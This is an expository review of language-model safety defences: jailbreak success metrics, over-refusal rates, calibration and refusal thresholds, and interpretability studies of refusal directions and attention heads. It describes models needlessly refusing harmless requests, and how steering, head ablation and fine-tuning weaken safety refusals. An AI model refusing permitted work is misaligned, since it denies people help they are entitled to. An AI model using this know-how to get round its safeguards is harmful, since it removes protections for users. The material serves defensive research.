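# Training and building language-model defences that are safe, calibrated and slow to refuse harmless requests

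## The three goals and how they are measured

A defence for a language model is any part of the system that keeps the model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests and add filters that read its inputs and outputs. Much of this work responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Stopping jailbreaks is hard because a defence must also meet two other demands. It can't refuse everything, because most people who write to a chatbot want something harmless and expect an answer. Operators who act on a system's scores also need those scores to match what happens, so about one in five requests that score 20% should turn out to be harmful.

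When a user sends a prompt, a guard classifier, a separate model that judges whether text is harmful, may screen it before the main model sees it. The main model then writes a response, which can itself be a refusal, and another guard classifier may screen that response before it reaches the user. With or without these guards, the system either answers or refuses. It may refuse because the answer could do harm (a safety refusal) or because the model does not know the answer (a knowledge refusal).

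### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial inputs that get past the defence. The definition leaves open how many tries the attacker has and who decides that an attack worked, and researchers fill in those blanks differently. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version, in which each of n harmful goals allows up to K responses:

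ASR = (number of goals for which the judge accepts at least one of up to K responses) / n

The judge, which can be a person, a list of phrases or another model, labels which responses are successes. The rate is a share of goals, not of responses, so it rises with K even when the attack gets no better.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate how much repeated tries can raise an attack's measured success rate. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time on a single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 test of the Llama 2 13B chat model, in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for a rival. They counted the best of 392 responses for their own attack but only a single response for the rival, so the gap between the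 two rates does not show which attack is stronger.

The choice of judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into languages for which models have little training data. They first judged the responses by keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it contains nothing of use to the attacker. The attacks scored 96.0% by this method, but only 2.7% when a model graded the responses against a written rubric.

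Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for one try per goal:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with α at 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are still 0.60 and 0.46 on average, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems. It has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the first, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second.

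Lists of harmful prompts can include harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written as violations of providers' usage policies, and found among them a request for tips on using adult dating apps. An evaluation that uses this prompt will count an answer as a successful attack and a refusal as safe behaviour, even though the model should answer. Such mislabelled prompts make an overcautious model look secure, and evaluators won't see the error unless they also measure over-refusal.

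### Over-refusal rate and coverage

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes over-refusal as the rejection of requests that appear potentially unsafe but are benign. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, a method that inspects a model's first response and corrects it where needed, give the usual formula along with its counterpart for harmful prompts:

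over-refusal rate = (harmless prompts refused) / (all harmless prompts in the test)

correct refusal rate = (harmful prompts refused) / (all harmful prompts in the test)

In one case, a model properly answered the question "How do I blow up a balloon?" until an intervention on its internal activations made it refuse. Test sets for over-refusal consist largely of harmless prompts like this one, which share vocabulary with harmful prompts. A system that refuses 5% of such a set probably refuses far less than 5% of ordinary users' prompts, since most of those contain nothing alarming.

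Evaluations need to report refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examines harmful prompts that an attacker has disguised with an encoding. Llama-3.1-8B had a refusal rate of 0.99 on these prompts, which is equally consistent with recognising the harm behind the encoding and with refusing anything encoded. Only harmless prompts in the same encoding can distinguish the two explanations. Harmless prompts also exposed a fault in the judge used to score whether attacks succeeded. On unencoded harmless prompts, where no attack can succeed, the judge reported success at rates between 0.61 and 0.70 across four models, because it was in effect detecting the absence of a refusal.

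Evaluators also define refusal differently. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a classifier to label each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a list of standard refusal sentences and counts a refusal when the similarity exceeds 0.6. It finds that the base Mistral-7B model refuses 1.33% of 913 hard harmless prompts. An evasive response that doesn't resemble a standard refusal would count as an answer, so 1.33% may be an undercount.

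Partial answers are harder to score. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) reports two scores for false refusal. The score from the FalseReject benchmark gives a model credit for engaging safely with part of a request, while the score from the XSTest benchmark counts a partial rejection as an error. The XSTest score also combines the rejection rate on harmless prompts (weighted 250/450) with the share of harmful prompts the model answered (weighted 200/450), so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure. A model that rejects 10% of harmless prompts and answers no harmful ones scores 5.6%, as does a model that rejects no harmless prompts and answers 12.5% of harmful ones.

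Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system answers. It counts justified and unjustified refusals alike, so it depends on the mix of prompts. A perfect defence has a coverage of 95% when 5% of prompts are harmful, and 50% on a benchmark where half are. The measure comes from research on abstention (declining to answer), which Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) survey in *Know Your Limits*. Formulas from that field need care when applied to safety. The survey lists a version of attack success rate that counts wrong answers to ordinary questions as failures. Suppose a system refuses all of 100 harmful prompts and answers 100 harmless questions, 20 of them wrongly. No attack has succeeded, but the formula gives 20/120, about 17%. Dividing the number of harmful prompts answered by the total number of harmful prompts gives the expected zero.

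### Two kinds of confidence

Papers on refusal use the word "confidence" for two different probabilities: that a request is harmful, and that an answer is correct. Neither determines the other. A model may know how to defeat a lock, so its answer would almost surely be correct, but that doesn't settle whether it should give the answer. If the same model is asked for the turnout in a village election of 1911, its answer has a high risk of being wrong but almost no risk of doing harm.

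Wen and colleagues' formal framework separates a model's confidence from alignment with human values. One function gives the model's confidence in its response, another gives the alignment of the request, or of the request and response together, with human values, and a third covers whether the question has an answer at all. The system declines outright if any of the three is zero. Wen and colleagues point out that alignment with human values is hard to express in terms of model confidence. The separation matters in practice because a method that makes a model better at recognising its own ignorance does not necessarily make it better at recognising harm.

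The term "false refusal" is used for more than one kind of refusal. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of models that answer questions from supplied documents, reports a "false refusal rate", the share of answerable questions that the model declined, and a "missed refusal rate", the share of unanswerable questions that it tried to answer. Both rates concern knowledge refusals, so a good score on them is no evidence that a model will avoid refusing harmless requests on safety grounds.

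The two probabilities also rest on different kinds of evidence. An evaluator can often check correctness against an answer key, but harm has to be judged by people or models applying a policy. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criterion an evaluator cares about from the judge used as a proxy for it, and the same distinction applies to a harm score. Such a score can be calibrated only relative to some policy. If the operator tightens the rules on medical advice, for example, scores that were well calibrated become too low, even though the classifier has not changed.

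### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, define expected calibration error (ECE) as the average distance between the two:

ECE = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |

Here f(X) is the probability that the system states for a case X, and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The inner term, E[Y | f(X)], is how often the outcome is 1 among cases with that score. Real data rarely contain many cases with exactly the same score, so in practice evaluators sort cases into groups, called bins, of similar score:

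ECE ≈ sum over bins of (cases in the bin / all cases) × | observed frequency in the bin − average score in the bin |

The need for bins is a weakness of ECE, and two papers that report it with different bins have not measured quite the same thing. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) calls ECE the canonical measure but says it cannot be tested with finite samples because of the binning. Rossellini and colleagues describe the standard estimates as unstable and biased.

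The Brier score avoids bins by comparing each probability p directly with its outcome y:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability, which is why the Brier score and other proper scoring rules can also serve as training rewards. A system can improve its Brier score by correcting its probabilities or by telling cases apart better, whereas ECE measures only how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

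Many paper titles contain the phrase "refusal calibration", which nearly always means refusal adjustment, or moving the boundary between refusing and answering, rather than calibration in the statistical sense. Chang and colleagues use the phrase in their subtitle, and their main metrics are the over-refusal rate and the correct refusal rate, neither of which compares a probability with a frequency. Their method does also include statistical calibration. It uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to turn a raw classifier score into a probability, and it sets its thresholds with a conformal procedure, which bounds an error rate from held-out examples. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) likewise pairs "calibration" with the aim of reducing over-refusal. A paper with such a title measures the calibration of stated probabilities only if it reports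 an ECE, a Brier score or a plot of scores against frequencies.

### Where to set the refusal threshold

What an operator gains from calibrated harm scores is a principled place to draw the line. Let p be the probability that answering would do harm, c_harm the cost of answering a harmful request, and c_refusal the cost of refusing a harmless one. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_refusal, because the refusal is a mistake only if the request was harmless. Answering has an expected cost of p × c_harm. Refusing is cheaper when

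(1 − p) × c_refusal < p × c_harm

and rearranging for p gives the rule: refuse when

p > c_refusal / (c_refusal + c_harm)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold for any decision between two classes. It depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so an operator does not have to measure the harm of an answer in absolute units. If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold is 1/10, and if the two are equally bad, it is 1/2. A filter that refuses above 0.5 therefore gives both errors equal weight, even if nobody chose that weighting.

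At a threshold of 1/10, the system refuses many requests that are probably harmless. This can be reasonable, just as in Elkan's example a bank can reasonably decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In that example, the cost of a mistake depends on the size of the payment. The consequences of a mistake also vary between prompts, so using the same threshold for insults and weapons is a rough simplification.

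The rule needs p to be right for the traffic the system receives. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability when the share of positive cases changes but the mix of cases within each class stays the same. The adjustment multiplies the old odds, p / (1 − p), by the ratio of the new background odds to the old ones. A score of 0.5 from a classifier calibrated on a test set that is half harmful becomes 0.05 in traffic where 5% of prompts are harmful. Chang and colleagues fit their Platt scaling on 175 prompts, 100 of them harmful. That is a sensible way to get enough harmful examples, but the resulting scores need to be converted before they are compared with a cost threshold for live traffic.

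### A worked example

In this example, a scorer sorts 1,000 prompts, 50 of them harmful, into three groups. The example assumes that the system answers every prompt it does not refuse, that each prompt is tried once, and that the judge is perfect. Under these assumptions, the attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts missed.

| Group | Prompts | Harmful | Harmless | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
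| High | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 60 | 12 | 48 | 0.2 |
| Low | 900 | 2 | 898 | about 0.002 |

Every score equals the observed frequency in its group, so ECE is practically zero. With penalties of 1 for a needless refusal and 9 for a harmful answer, the threshold is 0.1, and the system refuses prompts in the high and middle groups. It misses 2 of 50 harmful prompts (4%) and refuses 52 of 950 harmless ones (5.5%). The total penalty is 52 + 2 × 9 = 70.

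If the scorer gives the middle group 0.05 instead of 0.2 and nothing else changes, the ranking of the groups stays the same. ECE is low, at 60/1,000 × 0.15 = 0.009, and the Brier score rises only slightly, from 0.0152 to 0.0165. But 0.05 is below the threshold, so the system now answers the whole middle group and misses 14 of 50 harmful prompts, or 28%. The total cost nearly doubles, to 4 + 14 × 9 = 130, while over-refusal drops to 0.4%. An evaluator who tracked only ECE and over-refusal would conclude that the change had gone well.

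This is consistent with Rossellini and colleagues' proof that ECE limits how much a decision-maker loses by taking scores at face value. On their scale, where the penalties for the two kinds of error add up to 1, the average loss in the example rises from 0.007 per prompt to 0.013. The increase of 0.006 is within the bound of 0.009. But the bound applies to the average over all prompts, and 95% of them are harmless. The 12 extra harmful answers come from only 1.2% of the thousand prompts, but from about a quarter of the harmful ones.

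Binning can hide even that. Suppose the scorer also rates the low group slightly too high, at about 0.012. With ten equal-width bins, the low and middle groups both fall into the bin from 0 to 0.1, where the average score and the observed frequency are both 14/960. The binned ECE is then zero, even though the system misses 28% of the harmful prompts.

Anyone who sets a threshold should therefore check the scores near it and count errors separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Some theorists have moved in this direction. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) evaluates calibration by its effect on the people who act on the probabilities. Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure over ranges of scores, arguing that real decisions depend on whether a probability exceeds some cutoff. Their measure is also low in this example, at 0.009, because it too weights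 an error by how many cases it affects. But it makes the possible local error easy to calculate. In a range that holds 6% of the prompts, an overall error of 0.009 allows a local error of 0.009/0.06, or 0.15, which is the actual error in the middle group.

The damage is easy to repair once someone has found it, because the scorer still ranks the groups correctly. When a classifier ranks well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by trial on real data. Here, a threshold of 0.04 on the faulty scores restores the original decisions. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) examines the harder case, in which the decision-maker knows only that the scores may be off by some amount, and considers whether a different threshold, perhaps a lower one, would be better. For a defence meant to prevent serious harm, lowering the threshold seems the natural hedge, though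 it leads to more refusals.

A well-calibrated scorer can still fail to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. For example, a scorer that gives every prompt 0.05, the overall share of harmful prompts, has an ECE of zero. At a threshold of 0.1, the system answers everything and misses all 50 harmful prompts, at a cost of 450. The cost rule still picks the better option, because a constant score only allows answering everything or refusing everything, and refusing everything would cost 950. Calibration makes the threshold correct for the scores at hand, but if those scores don't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the operator has no good option. The Brier score does reflect the difference between the two scorers. It is 0.0475 for the constant scorer and 0.0152 for the original one.

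### The Pareto frontier

Moving the threshold on the original scorer yields four possible systems.

| Groups refused | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts refused | Coverage | Total cost at 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 450 |
| High | 28% | 0.4% | 96% | 130 |
| High and middle | 4% | 5.5% | 90% | 70 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 0% | 950 |

No system in the table is better than another on both error rates, so they all lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other system in the set does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Choosing among them requires a value judgment about how many times as bad a harmful answer is as a needless refusal. Refusing the high and middle groups is best if that ratio is between 4 and 449, so an operator can choose correctly with only a rough estimate. Below 4, refusing only the high group is better.

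The miscalibrated scorer has the error rates in the second row. Those rates are still on the frontier, but they suit an operator with other priorities. Correct scores with a threshold of 0.25 give the same two error rates and a lower ECE, so they are better when calibration is counted as a third goal. Correcting the scores without changing their order reduces neither blocking nor helpfulness, and it is about the only improvement in this field without a tradeoff.

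Other improvements require a better scorer. Suppose that a new classifier, which makes more use of context, moves 40 harmless prompts from the middle group to the low group and one of the two harmful prompts in the low group to the middle group. The middle group now has 21 prompts, 13 of them harmful, and the classifier gives it a matching score of about 0.62. At the old threshold of 0.1, the system misses 1 of 50 harmful prompts (2%) and refuses 12 of 950 harmless ones (1.3%). The faulty scorer with its repaired threshold of 0.04 missed 4%, refused 5.5% and had an ECE of 0.009, so all three goals have improved. The earlier system was off the frontier of what could be built, so no goal had to get worse for another to improve.

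Models can sometimes refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are still among its candidates for the next word. Their method changes the odds between those words and the refusal words while the model is writing, with no further training. On average over five datasets, refusals of harmless queries fell by 10.35% and refusals of malicious queries rose by 0.13%. The rise is too small to count as a safety gain, but the lack of a fall shows that the harmless refusals the method removed had not been making the models safer. Both figures describe refusal rates, so they don't measure calibration.

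When over-refusal falls and attack success rises, the developer may simply have moved the threshold, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot rule this out. A better test varies the old system's threshold over its whole range to see whether any setting matches the new system. If one does, the new method has added nothing beyond a change of threshold. The result holds only for the prompts in the test. In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows the defence rewords harmful prompts until they score low, so a system with a 4% attack success rate on the test can have a much higher rate under attack.

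## Why a change aimed at one goal moves the others

Declining a dangerous request and admitting ignorance are different decisions, but language models seem to use many of the same internal mechanisms for both. A developer who adjusts one behaviour can therefore change the other unintentionally. The evidence comes from measurements inside models and from experiments that changed one behaviour and then tested another. This work requires access to a model's internals, so most of it uses open models, typically with 7 to 9 billion parameters and released in 2024 or earlier.

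### Directions in a model's activations

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the next token. In Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, each list holds 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space.

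To find a direction for refusal, they take pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible, except that the model refuses one and answers the other. They record the activations at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply, and subtract:

refusal direction = average over pairs of (activations for the refused prompt − activations for the answered prompt)

The subtraction cancels most of what the two prompts have in common, such as topic and sentence form, and the averaging cancels the quirks of individual pairs. Any other difference that recurs across the pairs also ends up in the direction, so the prompts in each pair need to be closely matched.

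Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity near 0. Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding or removing a refusal direction changes whether a model refuses.

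### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Most work on refusal directions has dealt only with safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares safety refusals with knowledge refusals, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one set, the knowledge-refusal prompt asks for the phone number of a character in an invented novel, and its control asks for the Library of Congress's number. The safety-refusal prompt asks for the number of a named woman in the user's apartment building, and its control asks for that of the building's management office.

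GPT-4o-mini generated 600 candidate pairs of refusal prompts in 20 categories, including access to personal data and academic cheating. After several rounds of filtering, Son and colleagues kept a pair and its two controls only if all six of their test models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. This makes the comparison clean, but it removes the borderline prompts on which needless refusals are most likely.

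The six models were the released versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a version of each that Son and colleagues had trained further to refuse on both knowledge and safety grounds. For each model, they computed a knowledge-refusal direction and a safety-refusal direction at every layer. They later repeated the main measurements on two newer models.

| Model | Highest cosine similarity | Safety probe tested on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe tested on safety prompts |
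|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained further | 0.745 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained further | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.711 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained further | 0.699 | 0.863 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.781 | 0.836 | 0.580 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.721 | 0.841 | 0.608 |

In the six main models, the two directions are most similar between a quarter and halfway through the layers, where their cosine similarity is 0.70 to 0.79. Moving a model's activations 10 units along one direction at that depth therefore also moves them 7 to 8 units along the other.

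Some of this agreement may come from the instructions for writing controls, which favoured public institutions and official contact points on both sides. Both subtractions may therefore partly capture the difference between a particular person and a public body, rather than anything about refusal. Son and colleagues also built 125 matched examples from XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark, and found a cosine similarity of 0.756 in Qwen3.5-9B. This makes it less likely that the result depends on how they built the original set.

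The last two columns of the table concern probes, simple classifiers that Son and colleagues trained on the activations. A probe trained to separate safety-refusal prompts from their controls was right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge prompts. A probe trained on knowledge prompts was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend mostly on the shared part of the mechanism, while knowledge refusals depend more on a part specific to them.

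Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry. Some of the gap may arise because the safety probes had an easier task when tested on knowledge prompts. Knowledge probes reached about 95% accuracy on their own kind of prompt, while safety probes reached only 82% to 86% on theirs. A probe also fixes a cutoff along its direction, and a cutoff that suits knowledge prompts may be wrong for safety prompts even if the direction is right. The probes are good evidence that the two kinds of refusal are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence about why they differ.

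Son and colleagues also found that the shared direction makes generic refusal words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The difference between the two directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". This difference became pronounced only in the last few layers. They interpret this to mean that a model settles on refusing fairly early and represents the reason for refusing later.

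To test whether the directions affect behaviour, they added each one to the further-trained models' activations on control prompts, which the models normally answer. Both directions increased refusals on both kinds of control prompt. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. They also added random directions of the same size to check that the effect didn't come from just any disturbance. In one example, adding only the part specific to knowledge made a refusal sound more like an admission of ignorance, while adding only the part specific to safety made it sound more like a policy objection. All these tests pushed the models towards refusal, so they don't show how the models would respond to harmful requests after an edit in the opposite direction.

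### What happened when the models were trained

The training runs that produced the further-trained models give more direct evidence of coupling. For knowledge refusals, Son and colleagues used a method that teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer. For safety, they used the FalseReject data, which are meant to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests and still answer harmless ones. The results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, were:

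| Training | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmful AdvBench prompts refused | Trivia questions answered correctly | Trivia questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 21.4 | 63.1 | 17.2 |
| Knowledge only | 59.6 | 31.4 | 51.6 | 39.7 |
| Safety only | 12.4 | 64.8 | 48.5 | 32.3 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2 | 69.4 | 57.5 | 30.5 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8 | 95.4 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
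| Both mixed together | 16.0 | 70.8 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Teaching Llama to admit ignorance more than doubled its refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and safety training nearly doubled its refusals of trivia questions. Teaching Qwen to admit ignorance also raised its refusals of harmless prompts, from 35.3% to 54.8%, but the same training lowered Gemma's from 82.8% to 68.6%.

Training on knowledge and then on safety gave the best overall balance in all three model families. In the reverse order, Llama refused three-quarters of the harmless prompts, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.9% to 46.6%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses answers in general before knowledge training can make refusal more selective.

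The paper's figures suggest another explanation for Llama and Qwen. Llama refused only 12.4% of the harmless prompts after safety training alone, but 74.8% after knowledge training followed. Qwen's rate rose from 20.4% to 65.8%. It seems more likely that the knowledge training overwrote what the models had learned from FalseReject about harmless prompts, and that the better order works because they learn this last. A developer who wants to do safety training first could test this by mixing some FalseReject examples into the knowledge training.

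### Steering towards truthfulness

Knowledge refusals are one way to make a model more truthful. Another is to make it correctly state facts that it has learned but tends to get wrong. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that the second approach can weaken safety refusals.

They trained a very small add-on to Llama-3-8B on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, paired with wrong answers. The add-on can change the model along only one direction, which they call the hallucination direction. Steering along it makes false answers more likely, and steering against it, with a negative coefficient, is meant to make true answers more likely. They tested each setting on held-out TruthfulQA questions and on two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and StrongReject. An attack counted as successful if Llama Guard 3, a guard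 classifier, labelled the response unsafe.

| Steering coefficient | AdvBench attack success (%) | StrongReject attack success (%) | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (towards hallucination) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| 0 (no steering) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| −2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 15.6 |
| −3 | 27.9 | 40.9 | 20.2 |
| −4 | 68.7 | 61.3 | 23.0 |
| −5 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 26.1 |

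The harm to safety is small at mild settings, but so is the benefit. At −2, accuracy is 1.2 points higher than without steering, and attack success is 1.4 points higher on AdvBench and 2.5 on StrongReject. One step further, accuracy is 5.8 points higher, and attack success is 27 points higher on AdvBench and 41 on StrongReject. Testing only the mild settings would not reveal this jump.

The table includes no comparison with equally strong steering along a random direction or with strong steering towards hallucination, so it is still possible that any strong steering weakens refusal. The steady rise in accuracy does suggest that the model had not simply broken down. Mahmoud and colleagues also found higher attack success with ITI and TruthX, two published methods for improving truthfulness that work differently from their own. None of these experiments measured over-refusal, so the same edits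 may also have led the model to answer harmless requests it had been refusing.

The result need not conflict with Son and colleagues' training runs, where teaching a model to admit ignorance increased safety refusals, because admitting ignorance means declining more often, while correcting a misconception means giving an answer. Training a model to be more honest can therefore raise or lower its refusal of harmful requests, depending on which behaviour the training rewards. The absolute rates in the two papers are hard to reconcile. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.8% of AdvBench prompts in Mahmoud and colleagues' test but refused only 21.4% of them in Son and colleagues'. A response can be harmless without being a refusal, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, so comparisons within each paper are safer than comparisons between them.

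Mahmoud and colleagues traced the coupling to attention heads, the components of each layer that move information between tokens. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much less likely the model became to give a right or a wrong answer. A head supports hallucination if switching it off reduces the likelihood of the wrong answer more than that of the right one. They used the same procedure with refusals and harmful responses to find the heads that support refusal. The two groups overlapped, and attacks succeeded considerably more often when the top 20 overlapping heads were switched off.

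They also report that steering towards truthfulness suppressed the refusal heads. This result follows partly from how they chose the prompts. They looked for refusal heads on 157 prompts selected because steering had made the model answer them. The experiment with the disabled heads is better evidence that the heads matter for refusal, because it doesn't depend on comparing the steered and unsteered model.

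### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

A single head can carry several kinds of information at once, so protecting the whole head would also block useful learning. Mahmoud and colleagues' remedy separates this information with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They identify the features associated with refusal and discard those also associated with hallucination. During further training, they remove from each update the part that lies in the space spanned by the refusal features:

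new update = original update − its projection onto the refusal space

With the refusal space protected, the model can still learn from the rest of the update. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on harmless commonsense questions; they did not test it on the steering that had caused the damage in the table. Ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 67.2% to 76.4%, but it raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.9%. With protection, accuracy reached 75.1%, and attack success was 0.6% on AdvBench and zero on StrongReject. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered one of two TruthfulQA scores from 34.8 to 33.2, while the protected version raised it to 36.5.

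The difference was much larger when the training data also included harmful examples equal to 10% of the harmless set. Attack success on AdvBench was 55.2% after ordinary low-rank training and 4.0% when the refusal features were protected. Protecting randomly chosen features instead gave 40.0%, so most of the reduction came from the choice of features.

However, they overstate their main gain. They report that accuracy was about 19 points higher than after full fine-tuning. They give full fine-tuning an average of 56.2%, but its seven listed scores average 68.7%, so the gain is closer to 6 points. They also did not measure over-refusal after protection, so the method may have preserved needless refusals too.

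### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful training data

The same kind of overlap between harmful and harmless prompts can cause needless refusals. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains a harmful element, the deception, and several harmless ones, such as making a video and asking for help. A model that learns to refuse the whole request may also learn to associate the harmless parts with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these parts "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

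They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove only the harmful intent. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote the result at three further levels. The first changes only the wording, the second drops a detail, and the third keeps little beyond the general topic, such as obtaining documents in an office.

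Xue and colleagues used these prompts to test a version of Llama-3-8B from which its publisher had removed the safety training. They trained it to refuse again, with a penalty that combines errors on harmful and harmless examples:

total loss = α × loss on harmful prompts + (1 − α) × loss on harmless prompts

With α at 0.2, which gave harmless examples most of the weight, the model refused 71.4% of the triggers, 70.6% of the first-level rewrites, 64.3% of the second-level ones and 45.4% of the third-level ones. Before training, it had refused less than 4% at every level. With α at 1, which removes the harmless examples, the model refused all the triggers and 96.4% of the loosest rewrites.

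Xue and colleagues also checked ordinary user prompts not derived from the training data. They had trained a Llama-2 model to refuse, and the prompts it wrongly refused were closer to the triggers in its activations than the prompts it answered were. This is a correlation, but it fits the rewriting experiment, in which they varied the similarity themselves.

The harmless half of the training data can counteract the association, provided it covers the right prompts. The usual choice is a general collection of instructions such as Alpaca, whose prompts look little like the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 triggers paired with helpful answers. The averages for the retrained Llama-3-8B, over their five tests of harmless prompts and three of harmful ones, are:

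| Harmless training examples | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.5 | 83.4 |
| About 22,000 from Alpaca | 89.6 | 0.5 |
| 248 matched triggers | 28.5 | 4.4 |

With Alpaca, the model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, and with the matched examples it refused 1.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the matched examples greatly reduced average refusals of harmless prompts, from 67.5% to 28.5%, with a small loss of safety, as attack success rose from 0.3% to 3.2%.

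The remedy is still incomplete. Xue and colleagues write that it brings refusals below their level before training, but in their results for Llama-3-8B, refusals on OR-Bench, a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 16.8% before training to 59.2% afterwards. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying them. The trade-off was less favourable for this copy: average refusals of harmless prompts fell from 34.9% to 16.2%, while attack success rose from 2.8% to 13.3%. They scored both rates by keyword matching, so the true increase in harmful answers that would be useful to an attacker may be smaller.

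Making the harmless examples less similar to the harmful ones reversed the effect. With second-level rewrites as training data, refusals on a set of ordinary prompts rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, and attack success on one harmful benchmark fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Xue and colleagues treat this trade-off as inherent in safety training. It exists at least for this method, which uses the same few hundred examples to teach the model where the boundary between harmful and harmless requests lies.

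### Editing the representations themselves

Other researchers change how a model represents harmful and harmless prompts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained probes to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary harmless ones. The probes did this well, but they classified most of the harmless prompts that models needlessly refuse as malicious. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can't effectively distinguish these needlessly refused prompts from malicious ones.

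The test does not fully support that conclusion. The probes' training data included no harmless prompts on alarming subjects, so the probes may have learned to detect alarming subjects rather than harm. Training a probe to separate malicious prompts from needlessly refused ones would show whether the model's activations contain the difference.

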